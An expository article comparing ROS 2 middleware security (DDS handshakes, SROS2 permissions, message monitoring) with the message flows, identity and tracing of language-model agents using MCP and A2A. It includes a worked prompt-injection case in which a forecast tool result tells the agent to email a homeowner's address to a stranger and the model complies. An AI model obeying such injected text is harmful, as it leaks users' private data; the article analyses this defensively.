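# Robot Middleware Security and the Monitoring of Messages Inside Language-Model Agents

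## How messages move in robots and in language agents

Robot middleware is the software that carries messages between a robot's programs. A mobile robot usually runs several programs. One reads the laser scanner, another plans a route, another turns the wheels, and each depends on data from the others. Many developers build such robots on ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System. Despite its name, ROS 2 is a collection of open-source libraries and tools that runs on Linux, Windows or macOS. Macenski, Foote and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Operating System 2*, report that the designers of the first generation did not prioritize security and built no protection into the system. ROS 2 has authentication, encryption and access control, and roboticists have also written programs that check a robot's messages as they pass.

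In a language agent, a large language model chooses actions that other software carries out, such as querying a database or sending an email. Like a robot, the agent consists of components that exchange messages. Whether the methods roboticists developed for robots can protect language agents depends on how similar the message traffic is in the two systems.

### Nodes, topics, services and actions

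A small wheeled robot might have a scanner driver, a planner and a motor controller. In ROS 2 each of these is a node, a named unit of computation with one job. The planner decides how fast the robot should move and turn, and many times during a drive it publishes that velocity on a topic, a named channel that carries messages of one declared type. The motor controller receives the velocities by subscribing to the topic, named `/cmd_vel` by convention, so the planner does not address it directly.

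The *Topics* page of the official ROS 2 documentation describes this publish-subscribe system as anonymous and strongly typed. "Anonymous" means that a subscriber does not ordinarily check which publisher sent a message, although it can. An engineer can therefore replace the planner with a joystick without changing the motor controller. However, any other node that publishes on `/cmd_vel` can also move the wheels, unless a security policy blocks it. "Strongly typed" means that the software enforces the type of every field, so a field declared as an unsigned integer always holds one. Programmers have to agree on what the number represents, such as radians per second, because the software does not check this.

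Anonymity also makes recording easy. The command `ros2 bag record` creates one more subscriber, which copies messages without disturbing the rest of the robot. This is passive observation, because the recorder receives the velocity command alongside the motor controller and cannot stop the controller from receiving it.

Topics suit data that flows continuously. For a quick query, such as one about a robot's configuration, ROS 2's *Interfaces (topics, services, actions)* recommends a service, in which a client sends a request and a server returns the matching response. Published accounts differ on whether the client has to wait. The survey *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the client as blocked until the response arrives, but Macenski and colleagues write that the client's process need not block, which they count as a distinctive feature of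 ROS 2. Macenski and several co-authors develop the software, so their account is the better guide to what it permits.

ROS 2 uses actions for long jobs. The client sends a goal, and the server reports progress periodically and returns a result when the job ends. The client may cancel before then. Nav2, the navigation framework for ROS 2, relies heavily on actions, and its documentation gives the example of asking a robot to travel ten metres to the right. In the small robot, a phone app could send the planner such a goal, and the planner would publish velocities until the robot arrived. Lee and colleagues note that ROS 2 builds each action out of topics and services, so a single arrow on an engineer's diagram can represent several channels on the network.

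### From a node down to the network

A velocity command passes through several software layers between the planner and the motor controller. The planner's code calls a client library written for its programming language. The client libraries share a C library called rcl, which sits above the ROS middleware interface, rmw. This interface translates ROS objects into those of the middleware in use. In most robots, the middleware is an implementation of the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an open publish-subscribe standard also used in military, spacecraft and financial systems. DDS serializes the message and delivers it, and the layers on the receiving side unpack it for the motor controller.

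DDS is the common choice for carrying messages in ROS 2, but no longer the only one. The ROS 2 documentation lists Fast DDS as the default and Zenoh as fully supported. Zenoh is a lighter protocol that joined the standard packages with the 2025 release Kilted Kaiju. The security features of the DDS standard therefore do not automatically come with every ROS 2 robot.

DDS also assigns network identities to participants rather than to the nodes that programmers work with. Lee and colleagues explain that a participant normally corresponds to an operating-system process. Most deployments run one node per process, but a developer who wants to save memory or reduce delay can load the planner and the scanner driver into the same process. The two nodes then share one participant and have no separate identities on the network.

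Nodes find each other automatically. According to ROS 2's *Discovery*, when a node starts, it advertises its presence to the other nodes in its domain, a numbered group on the network, and they respond with information about themselves. Nodes repeat the advertisement periodically and also announce when they go offline. The nodes and the connections between them form what ROS 2's *Basic Concepts* calls the ROS graph. Woodall (2014), in *Topological Discovery and Communication Negotiation*, points out that this graph can differ from the physical grouping of the machines.

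Even small ROS 2 systems have more communication channels than their designers specify. In *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?*, Duits, El Moutaouakil and Malavolta (2026) ran three ROS 2 systems and recorded their connections, excluding actions. The tutorial example, one publisher and one subscriber, had 3 topics and 12 services. A simulated TurtleBot, a small teaching robot, had 8 nodes, 15 topics, 53 services and 64 connections, and a simulated robot arm had 40 nodes, 33 topics, 276 services and 402 connections. Many of the extra channels are for housekeeping. ROS 2 lets other programs read and change a node's settings through service calls, and it announces every change on a shared topic. Anyone writing a security policy has to account for these channels as well as those that carry application data, such as velocity.

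### One task through a language agent

An example language agent has a planner, a tool caller and a memory store. The planner is a language model together with the code that assembles its input. The tool caller is the program that turns the model's requests into actual tool calls, and the memory store is a database of notes that persists between conversations. A user asks the agent to find a dry day this week for a roof inspection in Leeds and to arrange a route there.

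The first message is the model's output, which is text with a part in a fixed structure that gives the name of a tool, `get_weather`, and an argument, the location Leeds. The output has no outside effect until the tool caller reads the structured part and sends a tool call to the weather service. The service returns a tool result, the forecast, and the tool caller adds it to the model's next input. The model then asks to save a note that Thursday looks dry, which is a memory write. When the user returns the next morning, the agent fetches the note, which is a memory read, and the note becomes part of the model's input. For the route, the agent sends a delegation message, which hands the job to a different agent run by a travel company.

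Many agents send their tool calls over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between a host, the application that runs the agent, and servers, which offer the tools. The host creates one client for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server. The host keeps the full conversation, enforces security policy and asks the user for consent, while servers are meant to receive only the context they need. Each server supplies a list of its tools. In the tool specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the entry for `get_weather` has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that declares `location` to be a string. The model selects a tool, the client calls it, and the client passes the result back to the model (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

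Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions in its July 2026 release, so every request now carries its own version and client details. A server that needs continuity across calls can issue a handle, a short reference that the model passes back as an argument in the next call. Some of the bookkeeping that a network protocol would normally do internally therefore passes through the model's text.

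Delegation between agents has its own protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 and which reached version 1.0 in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes the protocol in terms of a few objects. An agent publishes a card that states its skills and how to reach it. Another agent sends it a message, which may open a task, and the task produces artifacts, such as the finished route. The protocol treats the receiving agent as opaque, so the sender can see the task's states but not the tools, memory, model or plan behind them.

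Prompt injection, a hazard specific to this arrangement, is text in an agent's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. The forecast, the saved note and the travel agent's reply all enter the model's input as text alongside the user's request, and any of them might contain a sentence phrased as an order. Developers label the source of each passage and train models to give the user's words precedence, but this learned behavior can fail, whereas software enforces type checks in ROS 2. A memory store can prolong the problem, because a harmful sentence saved there may later reappear in the input looking like one of the agent's own notes.

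### The two systems side by side

Two of the three ROS 2 patterns have close counterparts in language agents. An MCP tool call works much like a service, with one request and one response. An A2A task resembles an action because both have a goal, progress updates, a result and a way to cancel. The anonymous topic has no close counterpart, since an MCP client connects to exactly one server and an A2A client contacts an agent at an address on that agent's card. An engineer therefore cannot record an agent's traffic by adding a subscriber, and has to place the recorder in the host or in a gateway on the message path.

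| | Small robot on ROS 2 | Small language agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Components | Nodes with one job each: scanner driver, planner, motor controller | A model and its host program, a tool caller, a memory store, tool servers, other agents |
| Is the graph fixed? | Nodes can join and leave at any time, but a finished robot usually starts a known set | The host controls which servers are connected; the model picks the next tool at each step, and tool lists can change during a run |
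| Typing of messages | Every topic, service and action has declared field types, which software enforces | Tool inputs follow a declared schema; results, notes and delegated requests are often free text |
| How often | Continuous streams on topics, with occasional service calls and goals | Single messages, paced by the steps of the model |
| Process boundaries | Usually one node and one DDS participant per process; several nodes may share | Host and MCP clients share a process; servers are local processes or remote services; other agents run elsewhere |

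Interposition means holding a message until a monitor has decided whether to release it. The difference in pace makes this more practical in many agents than on a robot's velocity topic. If a velocity command goes missing, the next one soon replaces it, but a moving robot cannot stop for a person to approve each command. An agent cannot recall an email once it is sent, but the email can usually wait a minute before it goes out. MCP allows for such a pause by letting a server answer a call with a notice that it needs further input, such as a confirmation from the user. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached.

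Process boundaries are less useful for checking messages in a language agent than in a robot. When the robot's planner and motor controller run in separate processes, middleware can check who sent a velocity command as it passes between them. In the agent, the model's output commonly reaches the tool caller inside the host, and MCP is used only when the call goes out to a server. Within the model's input, no process boundary separates the user's request from a stranger's web page.

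### The ROS 2 threat model

A threat model lists what a system must protect, who interacts with it and where harm could enter. The ROS 2 project published one as a draft, *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019), which was last revised in January 2021. Moulard and colleagues warn that it is not exhaustive, and they group the assets under privacy, integrity and availability. Privacy covers sensor data and stored data. Integrity covers the physical safety of people, the robot's body, the commands to its actuators (the devices that produce motion), its behaviour and its data. Availability covers computing power, sensor data and timely responses to commands.

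The draft lists six entry points: the channels between components, administration tools, the interfaces for remote applications, the infrastructure that delivers new code, the sensors, and physical access to the computer. It also lists six actors, from a person beside the robot to a cloud service that sends it commands, and classifies them by whether they are human, whether they are close enough for the robot to hurt them, and whether they have expert access. Its threat tables imply several kinds of attacker, though the draft does not classify them, including an outsider on the same network, someone with stolen credentials, the supplier of a malicious component or update, and someone with physical access to the machine.

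Moulard and colleagues score each threat from 1 to 3 on five criteria, such as damage and ease of exploitation, for a maximum of 15. Unauthorised writing to a channel scores 15 and a malicious component 14. A node that writes wrong data by accident scores 13, while an attacker who impersonates a component scores 10. These scores are their judgements rather than counts of incidents, but the high score for an ordinary bug matters because security tools do little about it. In the draft's worked example, a joystick-controlled TurtleBot, switching on the ROS 2 security tools (SROS2) stops outsiders from publishing on `/cmd_vel`. The tools do not stop a permitted node from flooding a channel or publishing nonsense.

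A security firm, Alias Robotics, later used the threat model to assess MARA, an industrial arm with ROS 2 running in every joint, and found 27 vulnerabilities, two of them critical. The manufacturer has since fixed one in which the drivers did not properly limit movement and could execute commands beyond an actuator's physical capabilities. Checking the sender's identity would not have fixed this flaw, because the drivers themselves needed to limit the commands they executed.

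Much of this list also applies to language agents. Tool calls correspond to actuator commands, the memory store to stored data, and the conversation, which MCP is designed to keep in the host, to private sensor data. Channels, administration tools and code delivery are entry points for any networked software. The travel company's agent is a close match for the robot that belongs to someone else, one of the six actors. Physical safety and nearness to the machine matter only when one of the agent's tools moves a physical object. Agents can also cause harms that the robot list barely covers, such as making an unwanted payment or deleting an archive.

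Sensors are the hardest part of a robot to match to a language agent. Tool results play the same role, since they bring outside information into the system's channels. Moulard and colleagues already recognise that someone may feed a robot false data through its sensors. They also describe a robot that uses a third-party object tracker to follow people at a speed proportional to their distance. The tracker never publishes a velocity, but a false position from it can make the robot accelerate dangerously. The message is well-formed and the tracker is allowed to send it on that channel, so only its content is harmful. Prompt injection has the same structure, but a sentence in a tool result can influence any action the agent is able to take. A false distance can only mislead the robot about distance, because the robot's program uses the number in one fixed way.

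### What it means for a practice to transfer

A robotics practice transfers to language agents when its assumptions about components, messages and boundaries also hold there. Being able to install the same mechanism in an agent is not enough. For example, encryption would work between a host and its servers, but it would still deliver an injected instruction intact.

To apply the test to a speed limit on the small robot, we can imagine a checker between the planner and the motor controller that blocks any command above half a metre per second. The rule depends on three assumptions. The first is that the planner and the motor controller are separate components, so that a checker can sit between them. The second is that the message has a numeric field whose meaning everyone agrees on. The third is that every command to the wheels passes through the checker, with no second route such as another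 publisher or a direct cable.

An agent with a payment tool can meet all three conditions. The host and the payment server are separate, the schema can declare an amount in a stated currency, and the host can send every call through a single gateway. If the agent can also run arbitrary code on a machine that holds the bank credentials, it can bypass the gateway, so the last condition fails and the gateway can't enforce the payment limit. An email tool can fail the second condition because its schema may declare the body to be a string, and every possible email satisfies that.

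## Identity, encryption and records of who sent a message

The safety of people near the small robot depends on who can publish on `/cmd_vel`, and by default anyone on the network can. Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues point out in *SROS2* (2022) that DDS lets any participant join any domain without authentication. ROS 2 has security features, but they stay off until an operator sets the environment variable `ROS_SECURITY_ENABLE` to true, even if all the necessary files are in place.

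### The five DDS security plugins

These features rely on DDS Security, an extension of the DDS standard that consists of five plugins. Each plugin is a module with a fixed interface, so a vendor can replace its contents. Fazzari (2019), in *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*, describes their jobs:

- Authentication verifies the identity of a participant.
- Access control limits what an authenticated participant may do, such as which topics it may write to.
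- Cryptography handles encryption, signing and hashing.
- Logging records security events.
- Data tagging attaches labels to individual messages.

In 2019 ROS 2 used only the standard's authentication, access control and cryptography features, because the standard makes logging and data tagging optional and some DDS implementations lacked them. Logging became available as an option in 2020. Fazzari describes no role for data tagging in ROS 2. For the three features it adopted first, ROS 2 uses the standard's built-in versions. Every compliant vendor must support these, so secured robots can work across vendors with little extra effort.

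### From a certificate to an encryption key

Before the robot starts, its owner sets up a certificate authority, a key pair used to certify other keys. The SROS2 tools can create one. The owner also divides the robot's programs into enclaves, groups of processes that share one identity and one security policy. For each enclave, the authority signs an X.509 certificate, a standard file that binds a public key to a name. The enclave keeps the matching private key and never transmits it. It also holds a copy of the authority's certificate, so it can check other enclaves' certificates without contacting the authority.

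When the planner's participant discovers the motor controller's, the two exchange three messages. Lauser, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distribution and Redistribution*, set out the exchange in detail, and Kim, Smereka and colleagues (2018), in *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2*, give the names of the messages:

1. HandshakeRequest. The participant with the lower identifier starts. It picks a random 256-bit number, the challenge, and makes a new Diffie-Hellman key pair, which has a private half and a public half. It sends the challenge, the public half, its certificate and its permissions document.
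2. HandshakeReply. The second participant checks the certificate, then picks its own challenge and makes its own Diffie-Hellman pair. It signs both challenges and both public halves, together with hashes (short fingerprints) of the data each side has supplied. It sends the signature with its own certificate and permissions document.
3. HandshakeFinal. The first participant checks the second one's certificate and signature, signs the same values and returns its signature.

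An attacker with a stolen copy of a certificate still cannot pass the handshake, because the signatures require the private key. Replaying a recording of an earlier handshake also fails, because each handshake uses new challenges.

Both sides can now compute the same secret. If their private halves are *a* and *b*, the public halves are *g*^*a* and *g*^*b*, where *g* is a number that everyone knows. The planner raises the controller's public half to the power *a*, the controller raises the planner's to the power *b*, and both obtain *g*^(*ab*). The shared secret is

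*s* = SHA-256(*g*^(*ab*)),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. An eavesdropper sees both public halves but has no practical way to compute *g*^(*ab*) from them. According to Kim and colleagues, the participants derive master secrets from *s* and the two challenges. They then protect their messages with AES-GCM, a cipher that encrypts a message and adds a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that only someone with the key can compute.

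Kim and colleagues also criticised the design because, in their account, the certificate fixes each participant's Diffie-Hellman key, so a thief who obtained the private key could decrypt every previously recorded message. This objection does not fit the handshake Lauser and colleagues describe, in which each side makes a new Diffie-Hellman pair every time and uses the long-term key only to sign. With this handshake, a thief could impersonate the robot in future but could not read old recordings.

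Encryption noticeably reduced performance in tests that Kim and colleagues ran between two machines with an early release of ROS 2. SROS2 nearly doubled the delay in some cases over a wired connection and cut throughput almost in half over Wi-Fi. A virtual private network, which encrypts all traffic between two machines, reduced performance less. In a language agent, the delay from encryption matters less because a model usually takes far longer to respond than a cipher takes to run.

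By default, a node that cannot find its security files starts without security, and secured participants do not communicate with it. If this happens to the motor controller, it stops receiving the planner's commands but can receive commands from any unsecured program on the network. An operator can prevent this by setting `ROS_SECURITY_STRATEGY` to `Enforce`, which makes the launch fail when the files are missing.

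### An authentic message can still be harmful

People often call a message "secure" to mean that its sender is known, that it hasn't been altered, that its content is secret, or that its content is trustworthy. DDS Security can provide the first three properties. The robot's owner chooses a level of protection for each topic: none, `SIGN`, which adds a message authentication code (MAC), or `ENCRYPT`, which also hides the content.

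Even the first property is harder to guarantee when a topic has several subscribers. Anyone who can check a MAC also has the key to create one, unlike a signature made with a private key, so one subscriber could produce a message that another would accept as the planner's. Lauser and colleagues describe stronger versions of both levels, "with origin authentication", that prevent this, and Kim and colleagues mention additional MACs specific to each reader. The settings file that SROS2 generates, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues print it, uses plain `SIGN` and `ENCRYPT`. With those settings, a valid MAC on a velocity command shows that it came from the planner or from another program that holds the planner's key.

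Lauser and colleagues found that the encrypted protocol does not guarantee freshness, so a receiver can accept a genuine message a second time. They confirmed this in OpenDDS, an open-source implementation. A repeated command to drive forward could be dangerous even if nobody has altered it.

To test the four properties on a language agent, suppose the roof-inspection agent runs its planner and tool caller as separate processes, each with its own certificate, and DDS Security protects all messages between them. The weather service returns a forecast that includes a request to email the homeowner's address to a stranger. The model treats the request as an instruction, and the planner asks the tool caller to send the email.

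| Property | What provides it in DDS | Result for the planner's request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known sender | Certificates and the handshake, plus origin authentication when there are several receivers | Holds: the planner sent it |
| Unaltered message | The MAC | Holds: nothing changed on the way |
| Secret message | AES-GCM encryption | Holds: outsiders cannot read it |
| Trustworthy message | None of the plugins | Fails: the request serves a stranger |

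Nobody has stolen a key or broken a cipher, so the tool caller has no cryptographic reason to refuse the planner's request. A log of senders would correctly name the planner, but an investigator would still have to find out what led the planner to send the request. Similarly, when the object tracker sends a robot a false position, the message is authentic but not trustworthy.

### Encryption and inspection

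Encryption also blocks monitors that don't have keys. A program that checks velocity commands against a speed limit has to read the velocity, so it needs keys if the planner encrypts its messages. In DDS, a monitor usually gets them by joining as a participant, which requires a certificate, permission to read the topic and a handshake with each publisher. The robot's owner must then protect the monitor's keys too, because an intruder who took over a monitor with access to every topic could read them all.

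Joining also makes the monitor an extra subscriber. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *ros2probe*, measured the effect on robots without encryption. DDS normally sends each subscriber a separate copy of a message, so a topic with *n* subscribers, messages of size *s* and a rate of *f* messages per second takes up a bandwidth of

*B*(*n*) = *n* · *s* · *f*.

A monitor that subscribes to a topic adds network traffic equal to the message size times the publishing frequency, which is harmless only while the network has spare capacity. In one set of tests, the added traffic was trivial for velocity commands, at about 0.03 megabits per second, but about 435 megabits per second for the three-dimensional scans from one front sensor. The researchers also sent about 830 megabits per second of data typical of a self-driving vehicle over a gigabit cable. Without a monitor, the subscriber lost no messages.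 It lost 38.5% of them when a standard ROS 2 tool measured the rate of the front sensor's topic, and 75.5% when the standard recorder saved every topic.

The recorder's copy may also differ from what the robot received. In another test, Yu and colleagues made the network drop 10% of packets at random. The recorder and the subscriber lost similar numbers of messages, but only 9% of the messages the subscriber lost were also missing from the recording. An investigator who used such a recording to decide whether a motor controller had received a stop command could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

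Yu and colleagues built ros2probe to avoid both problems. It copies packets at the network interface without joining the DDS domain and uses the packet headers to select the topics an engineer requested. It added no traffic to the network, and its record of losses matched the subscriber's exactly. Each data packet carries a 16-byte identifier, with 12 bytes for the participant and 4 for the publisher within it. DDS discovery does not reveal which node owns which publisher, so ros2probe takes node names from a built-in ROS 2 topic where each participant lists its nodes.

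This method depends on unencrypted traffic, and Yu and colleagues report no test with DDS Security switched on. The settings file from SROS2 encrypts discovery messages as well as payloads, so a passive observer probably could not read the topic names either. Deng, Xu and colleagues, in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, note that when a publisher sends one message to several receivers, the packets have the same source address, similar lengths and almost the same timing. An observer can still use these patterns to infer which programs communicate. The paper treats this as a privacy leak, but a monitor without keys could use roughly the same information.

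Passive observers also miss any message that never reaches a network interface. In ROS 2, two processes can exchange such messages through shared memory. In many language agents, the most important message, the model's request for a tool, stays on the host on its way to the tool caller. A monitor in the host can read that request without extra keys, because the host encrypts it only afterwards, when sending it to a remote server. Encryption therefore interferes less with inspection in a language agent, provided that the developer controls the host and trusts it with the plaintext.

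### What a ROS 2 robot can record

In 2022 Deng and colleagues argued that an operator would struggle to trace a malicious message because ROS 2 messages contain no publisher information and SROS2 provides no logging. Both statements were too strong even for Foxy, the 2020 release they focused on.

In Foxy, ROS 2 gave receiving programs a field called `publisher_gid`, which identifies the publisher of each message. ROS 2's *Program Listing for File types.h* shows the same field in Iron, a later release, along with sequence numbers for publication and reception. The latest documentation of a ROS 2 library for Rust, Docs.rs' *MessageInfo*, also includes it. Deng and colleagues are right about the message body, since a velocity command has no field for its author. The identifier may not be unique across processes and machines, since ROS 2's *Todo List* for Jazzy, the release after Iron, describes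 such uniqueness as a future goal. It is also a number rather than the name on a certificate, so a program that needs to know which enclave sent a command has to match the number to the name.

Foxy also supported security logging. Fazzari (2020), in *ROS 2 Foxy Fitzroy and its Enhanced Security Monitoring*, reports that the software company Canonical added it to ROS 2 and to the default DDS implementation, now called Fast DDS. Of the three main DDS implementations, only RTI's Connext had supported the logging plugin before, and Cyclone DDS still lacked it. In Fazzari's demonstration, two programs held certificates from different authorities. The sender appeared to run normally, but the receiver got nothing because the sender could not verify the receiver's certificate, and the log recorded this failure. ROS 2's *Program Listing for File rmw_security_logging.hpp* shows that logging code is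 still present in Iron, and its *Define RMW_CONNEXT_ENV_SECURITY_LOG_PUBLISH* shows the same for Jazzy.

Deng and colleagues complained more broadly that nobody can hold a node accountable for its messages, and the log only partly solves this problem. Most of the events Fazzari describes are failures and surprises, such as an unauthenticated node trying to join or a node trying to use an unexpected topic. A permitted planner that publishes a dangerous speed on its usual topic triggers no security event. To catch that, the operator also needs to record the messages, which adds the overhead that Yu and colleagues measured.

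Operators can write the security log to a file or publish it on a DDS topic. The Object Management Group (OMG), which maintains the DDS standard, shows in *DDS-SECURITY 1.3b1 RTF* that this topic has its own access control, so a program that collects the logs needs permission to read them. Version 1.2 of DDS Security introduced keys that the owner distributes in advance, but the same page lists as an open problem that the description of the plugins for those keys has no section on logging. According to OMG's *The DDS Foundation Announces Latest DDS Security Specification, plus Vendor Interoperability Testing* (2024), the new keys help participants withstand attempts to overload them. Version 1.2 also lets systems change keys after the owner revokes a certificate, which is useful for robots that run for months.

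### Language agents on robot middleware

RTI's *GENESIS* is a Python framework that puts language agents directly on DDS, using the company's Connext product. A service advertises its functions on a shared topic, and agents on other machines find them without configured addresses. If an agent finds 200 functions, a classifier selects the five to ten most relevant and shows only those to the model. Agents can also call each other as tools. In one example, a personal assistant passes a question to a weather agent. The framework publishes monitoring events on topics, so an engineer can observe the agents by adding a subscriber, which is not possible with MCP.

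GENESIS does not yet have the protections described above. As of March 2026, its README, the repository's introductory document, listed authentication, encryption and access control through the DDS Security plugins as "planned". Upchurch's conference abstract, *GENESIS*, describes the framework's data exchange as secure, but the README is more specific and therefore the better guide. The project is young. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the repository to 8 January 2026 and recorded its latest update on 19 February. RTI lists GENESIS among its public GitHub repositories.

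Open discovery is a greater risk for a language agent than for a robot. In GENESIS, a function advertised by an unknown program may become one of the model's options, and its description may become part of the model's input. Authentication would let the owner decide which programs may advertise functions. It would fit GENESIS well because the README's examples run each agent and service as a separate program, which could have its own certificate.

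### Identity and traces in MCP and A2A

Most language agents use web security instead of DDS security. MCP makes authorization optional. When a client connects to a remote server over HTTP, it can present an access token under OAuth, a standard that lets users allow one application to act on their account in another. The server must check that the token is valid for that specific server. A local server that the host starts as a subprocess usually takes its credentials from its environment instead.

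An OAuth token generally identifies an application and the access that a user or organisation has given it, but not which component inside the application composed the request. The client details in an MCP request do not reliably identify the component either, because the client supplies its own name. MCP's core protocol does not define signatures for individual tool calls or results. Connections to remote servers normally use TLS, the encryption that secure websites use, which protects a message only while it travels. Once the host has added the forecast to the model's input, no signature remains attached to it.

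Access tokens are also easier to misuse than the private keys in DDS. Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires, whereas a DDS participant proves that it holds a private key without sending the key.

A2A also handles identity mainly at the connection level. An agent's card states how callers must authenticate. The options include API keys, OAuth and mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates, as in the DDS handshake. Version 1.0 allows an agent's publisher to sign the card so that clients can detect forgery or alteration. For the travel company's agent, the signature would cover the description of its skills but not the routes it later sends. A dishonest company could still sign a false description.

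To keep records, many developers use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing what software does. A trace consists of spans, each representing one operation. A span has a start time, an end time, an identifier and usually a link to the operation that caused it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI cover model calls, agent runs and tool executions. A span can include the names of the agent, model and tool, and the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes). Prompts, tool arguments and tool results are optional because they may contain private data. A trace might therefore show that the planner's run led to an email but leave out the email's text.

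RTI's *Resource Library* describes how to send DDS Security logs through OpenTelemetry, so a company that runs both robots and agents could collect these logs and its agent traces in one system. The two would complement each other, because a DDS security log mostly contains problems with identity and permission, while an agent trace covers ordinary operation. Both depend on the software that writes them. The host supplies the names in an agent trace without cryptographic proof, so the trace can help find mistakes in a working host but is weak evidence if an intruder controls the host.

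### One model in several roles

A DDS certificate identifies a participant, so it cannot show which of the nodes sharing that participant sent a message. If the planner and the scanner driver share one, a velocity command from either passes the same checks. The node names that ros2probe reads do not prove which node sent the command, because the participant supplies them itself. The owner can distinguish the nodes by running them in separate processes, each with its own enclave.

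This problem is often harder for language agents. Suppose the roof-inspection agent uses one model to summarise web pages, plan the work and review the plan, and the host switches roles by changing the instructions in the model's input. A certificate for the host covers all three roles, so it cannot show whether an approval came from the reviewer or the planner. A trace can show this if the host labels each call with the role it has set. Ordinary software writes that label, so the model cannot change it by writing different text.

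Developers can also give each role its own process, input and key. The tool caller could then reject any approval that does not come from the reviewer's process. The key would identify the program that assembled the input and received the output, even if all three programs call the same model at the same provider. This would help because the summariser, which reads strangers' web pages, would have no key to sign approvals. But if the summary repeats an injected sentence, the reviewer could still approve a harmful plan, and that approval would be authentic.

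Separate keys do not help if all three roles share one input, because the word "reviewer" is then part of the text, and a web page can contain the same word.

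## Permission to send, receive and call

A certificate identifies the small robot's planner, but the planner also needs permission to publish on `/cmd_vel`. The robot's owner lists what each enclave may publish and subscribe to, and the DDS access control plugin enforces the list. Developers have started to write similar lists for the tool calls of language agents. Such a list could stop the injected request to email the homeowner's address, even though that request passed every cryptographic check.

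### The governance file and the permissions file

The plugin reads two XML files. The governance file sets rules for the whole domain. The permissions file lists what one participant may do and applies only to the participant whose certificate has the matching name. As Fazzari explains, a certificate authority that the plugin trusts must sign both files, so a program cannot widen its own permissions by editing the file.

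The authority that signs these files can be separate from the one that signs identities, but White and Arguedas (2020) report in *ROS 2 Security Enclaves* that one authority does both by default. Anyone who stole its private key could create an identity and grant it any permission. White and Arguedas therefore tell owners to remove the folder containing this key before copying the other files to the robot.

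The governance file that SROS2 generates, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues print it, includes these settings:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `allow_unauthenticated_participants` | false | A program without a valid certificate cannot join |
| `enable_join_access_control` | true | Participants check a newcomer's permissions when it joins |
| `enable_write_access_control` | true, for all topics | Publishing requires permission |
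| `enable_read_access_control` | true, for all topics | Subscribing requires permission |
| `data_protection_kind` | ENCRYPT, for all topics | DDS encrypts the content of messages |

If the owner changed the first setting to true, programs without certificates could join. Secured participants would communicate with them only on unprotected topics, according to the Cyclone DDS manual, which Rust Digger's *access control config* reproduces.

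One principle in the ROS 2 design article on access control is to keep encryption rules separate from authorisation rules, and the two files roughly follow it. SROS2 is less flexible within the governance file, where a single rule with the wildcard `*` covers every topic. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that their tools make it difficult to configure encryption and authentication separately.

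### A policy for the `chatter` topic

The standard ROS 2 demonstration has a talker, which publishes short text messages on a topic called `chatter`, and a listener, which prints them. In ROS 2's *Setting access controls*, each program has its own enclave. The owner writes a policy that lets the talker publish on `chatter` and the listener subscribe to it. The command `ros2 security create_permission` translates the policy into DDS terms, where the topic is named `rt/chatter`, and signs the result. Both programs also get permission for the housekeeping channels used to read and change their settings. Everything else is denied by default, so the listener cannot subscribe to any other topic.

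Suppose a third program tries to publish on `chatter`. If it has no certificate, it cannot join the domain. If it has the certificate of another enclave, such as one for a camera, it can join, but its permissions file does not mention `chatter`. As Deng and colleagues describe, the program's code can still call the publishing function for any topic, but the DDS participant underneath refuses the request. The listener's participant also checks the program's signed permissions, which it received during the handshake, so it can ignore an unauthorized publisher even if the publisher's own software failed to stop it.

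The rule helps unless the third program runs in the talker's enclave, where it has the talker's permissions. The rule also doesn't restrict what a message contains. An owner can decide who may publish on `/cmd_vel` but can't set a maximum speed there, because a permissions file has no field for one.

### What nodes lose when they share an enclave

Nodes that share a process also share one DDS participant and its single identity, so the owner has to merge their permissions. If two nodes need the sets of permissions *P*₁ and *P*₂, their shared enclave needs

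*P* = *P*₁ ∪ *P*₂,

and each node can use all of *P*.

In the small robot, the planner needs to publish velocities, and the scanner driver needs to publish only scans. If they share an enclave, the driver can also publish velocities, so a fault in it can move the wheels. This breaks the principle of least privilege, under which each component should have only the permissions its job requires.

ROS 2 originally gave every node its own participant, but White and Arguedas argue that separate identities within one process offered little protection. The nodes share memory, so one node's code can access another's credentials. A merged enclave, which combines the nodes' permissions, at least accurately describes what the process can do, and an analysis tool can check those permissions for unwanted information flows. Because of the shared memory, they also question whether ROS 2 should let one process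 load several enclaves.

An owner can also use one enclave for every process on a robot, or for a whole swarm. This leaves fewer files to manage but gives every program in the group the same rights. Programs can also end up sharing an enclave by accident. In the launch files that White and Arguedas describe, a program without a stated enclave uses the one at the root of the directory, so if a launch file specifies no enclaves, all its programs share one set of permissions.

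### Deriving a policy from a running robot

Even a small robot has dozens of channels, and writing a rule for each is tedious. SROS2 can draft the policy. The command `ros2 security generate_policy` inspects the running ROS graph and records which topics each node publishes and subscribes to. Another command creates the keys, certificates and signed permissions files. The Open Source Robotics Foundation (OSRF) warns in its guide to securing robot fleets that the draft covers only the graph at the time of inspection and can miss publishers, subscribers and services that appear later.

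Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried this method on a simulated TurtleBot3 running Navigation2 (Nav2) and SLAM Toolbox, which builds a map while tracking the robot's position. They describe two ways to begin. An engineer can run the robot on a controlled network with security off, which makes debugging easier. Or the engineer can issue temporary keys and turn off only access control, which lets them observe a robot in the field on an untrusted network.

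SROS2 then captures the graph and drafts the policy. The engineer restarts the robot with access control on, checks the log for refused operations, adds the missing permissions and repeats this until the robot works. The researchers regard some refusals as practically unavoidable for software as complex as Navigation2. These occur mainly because a snapshot easily misses brief events, such as a service request or an action goal.

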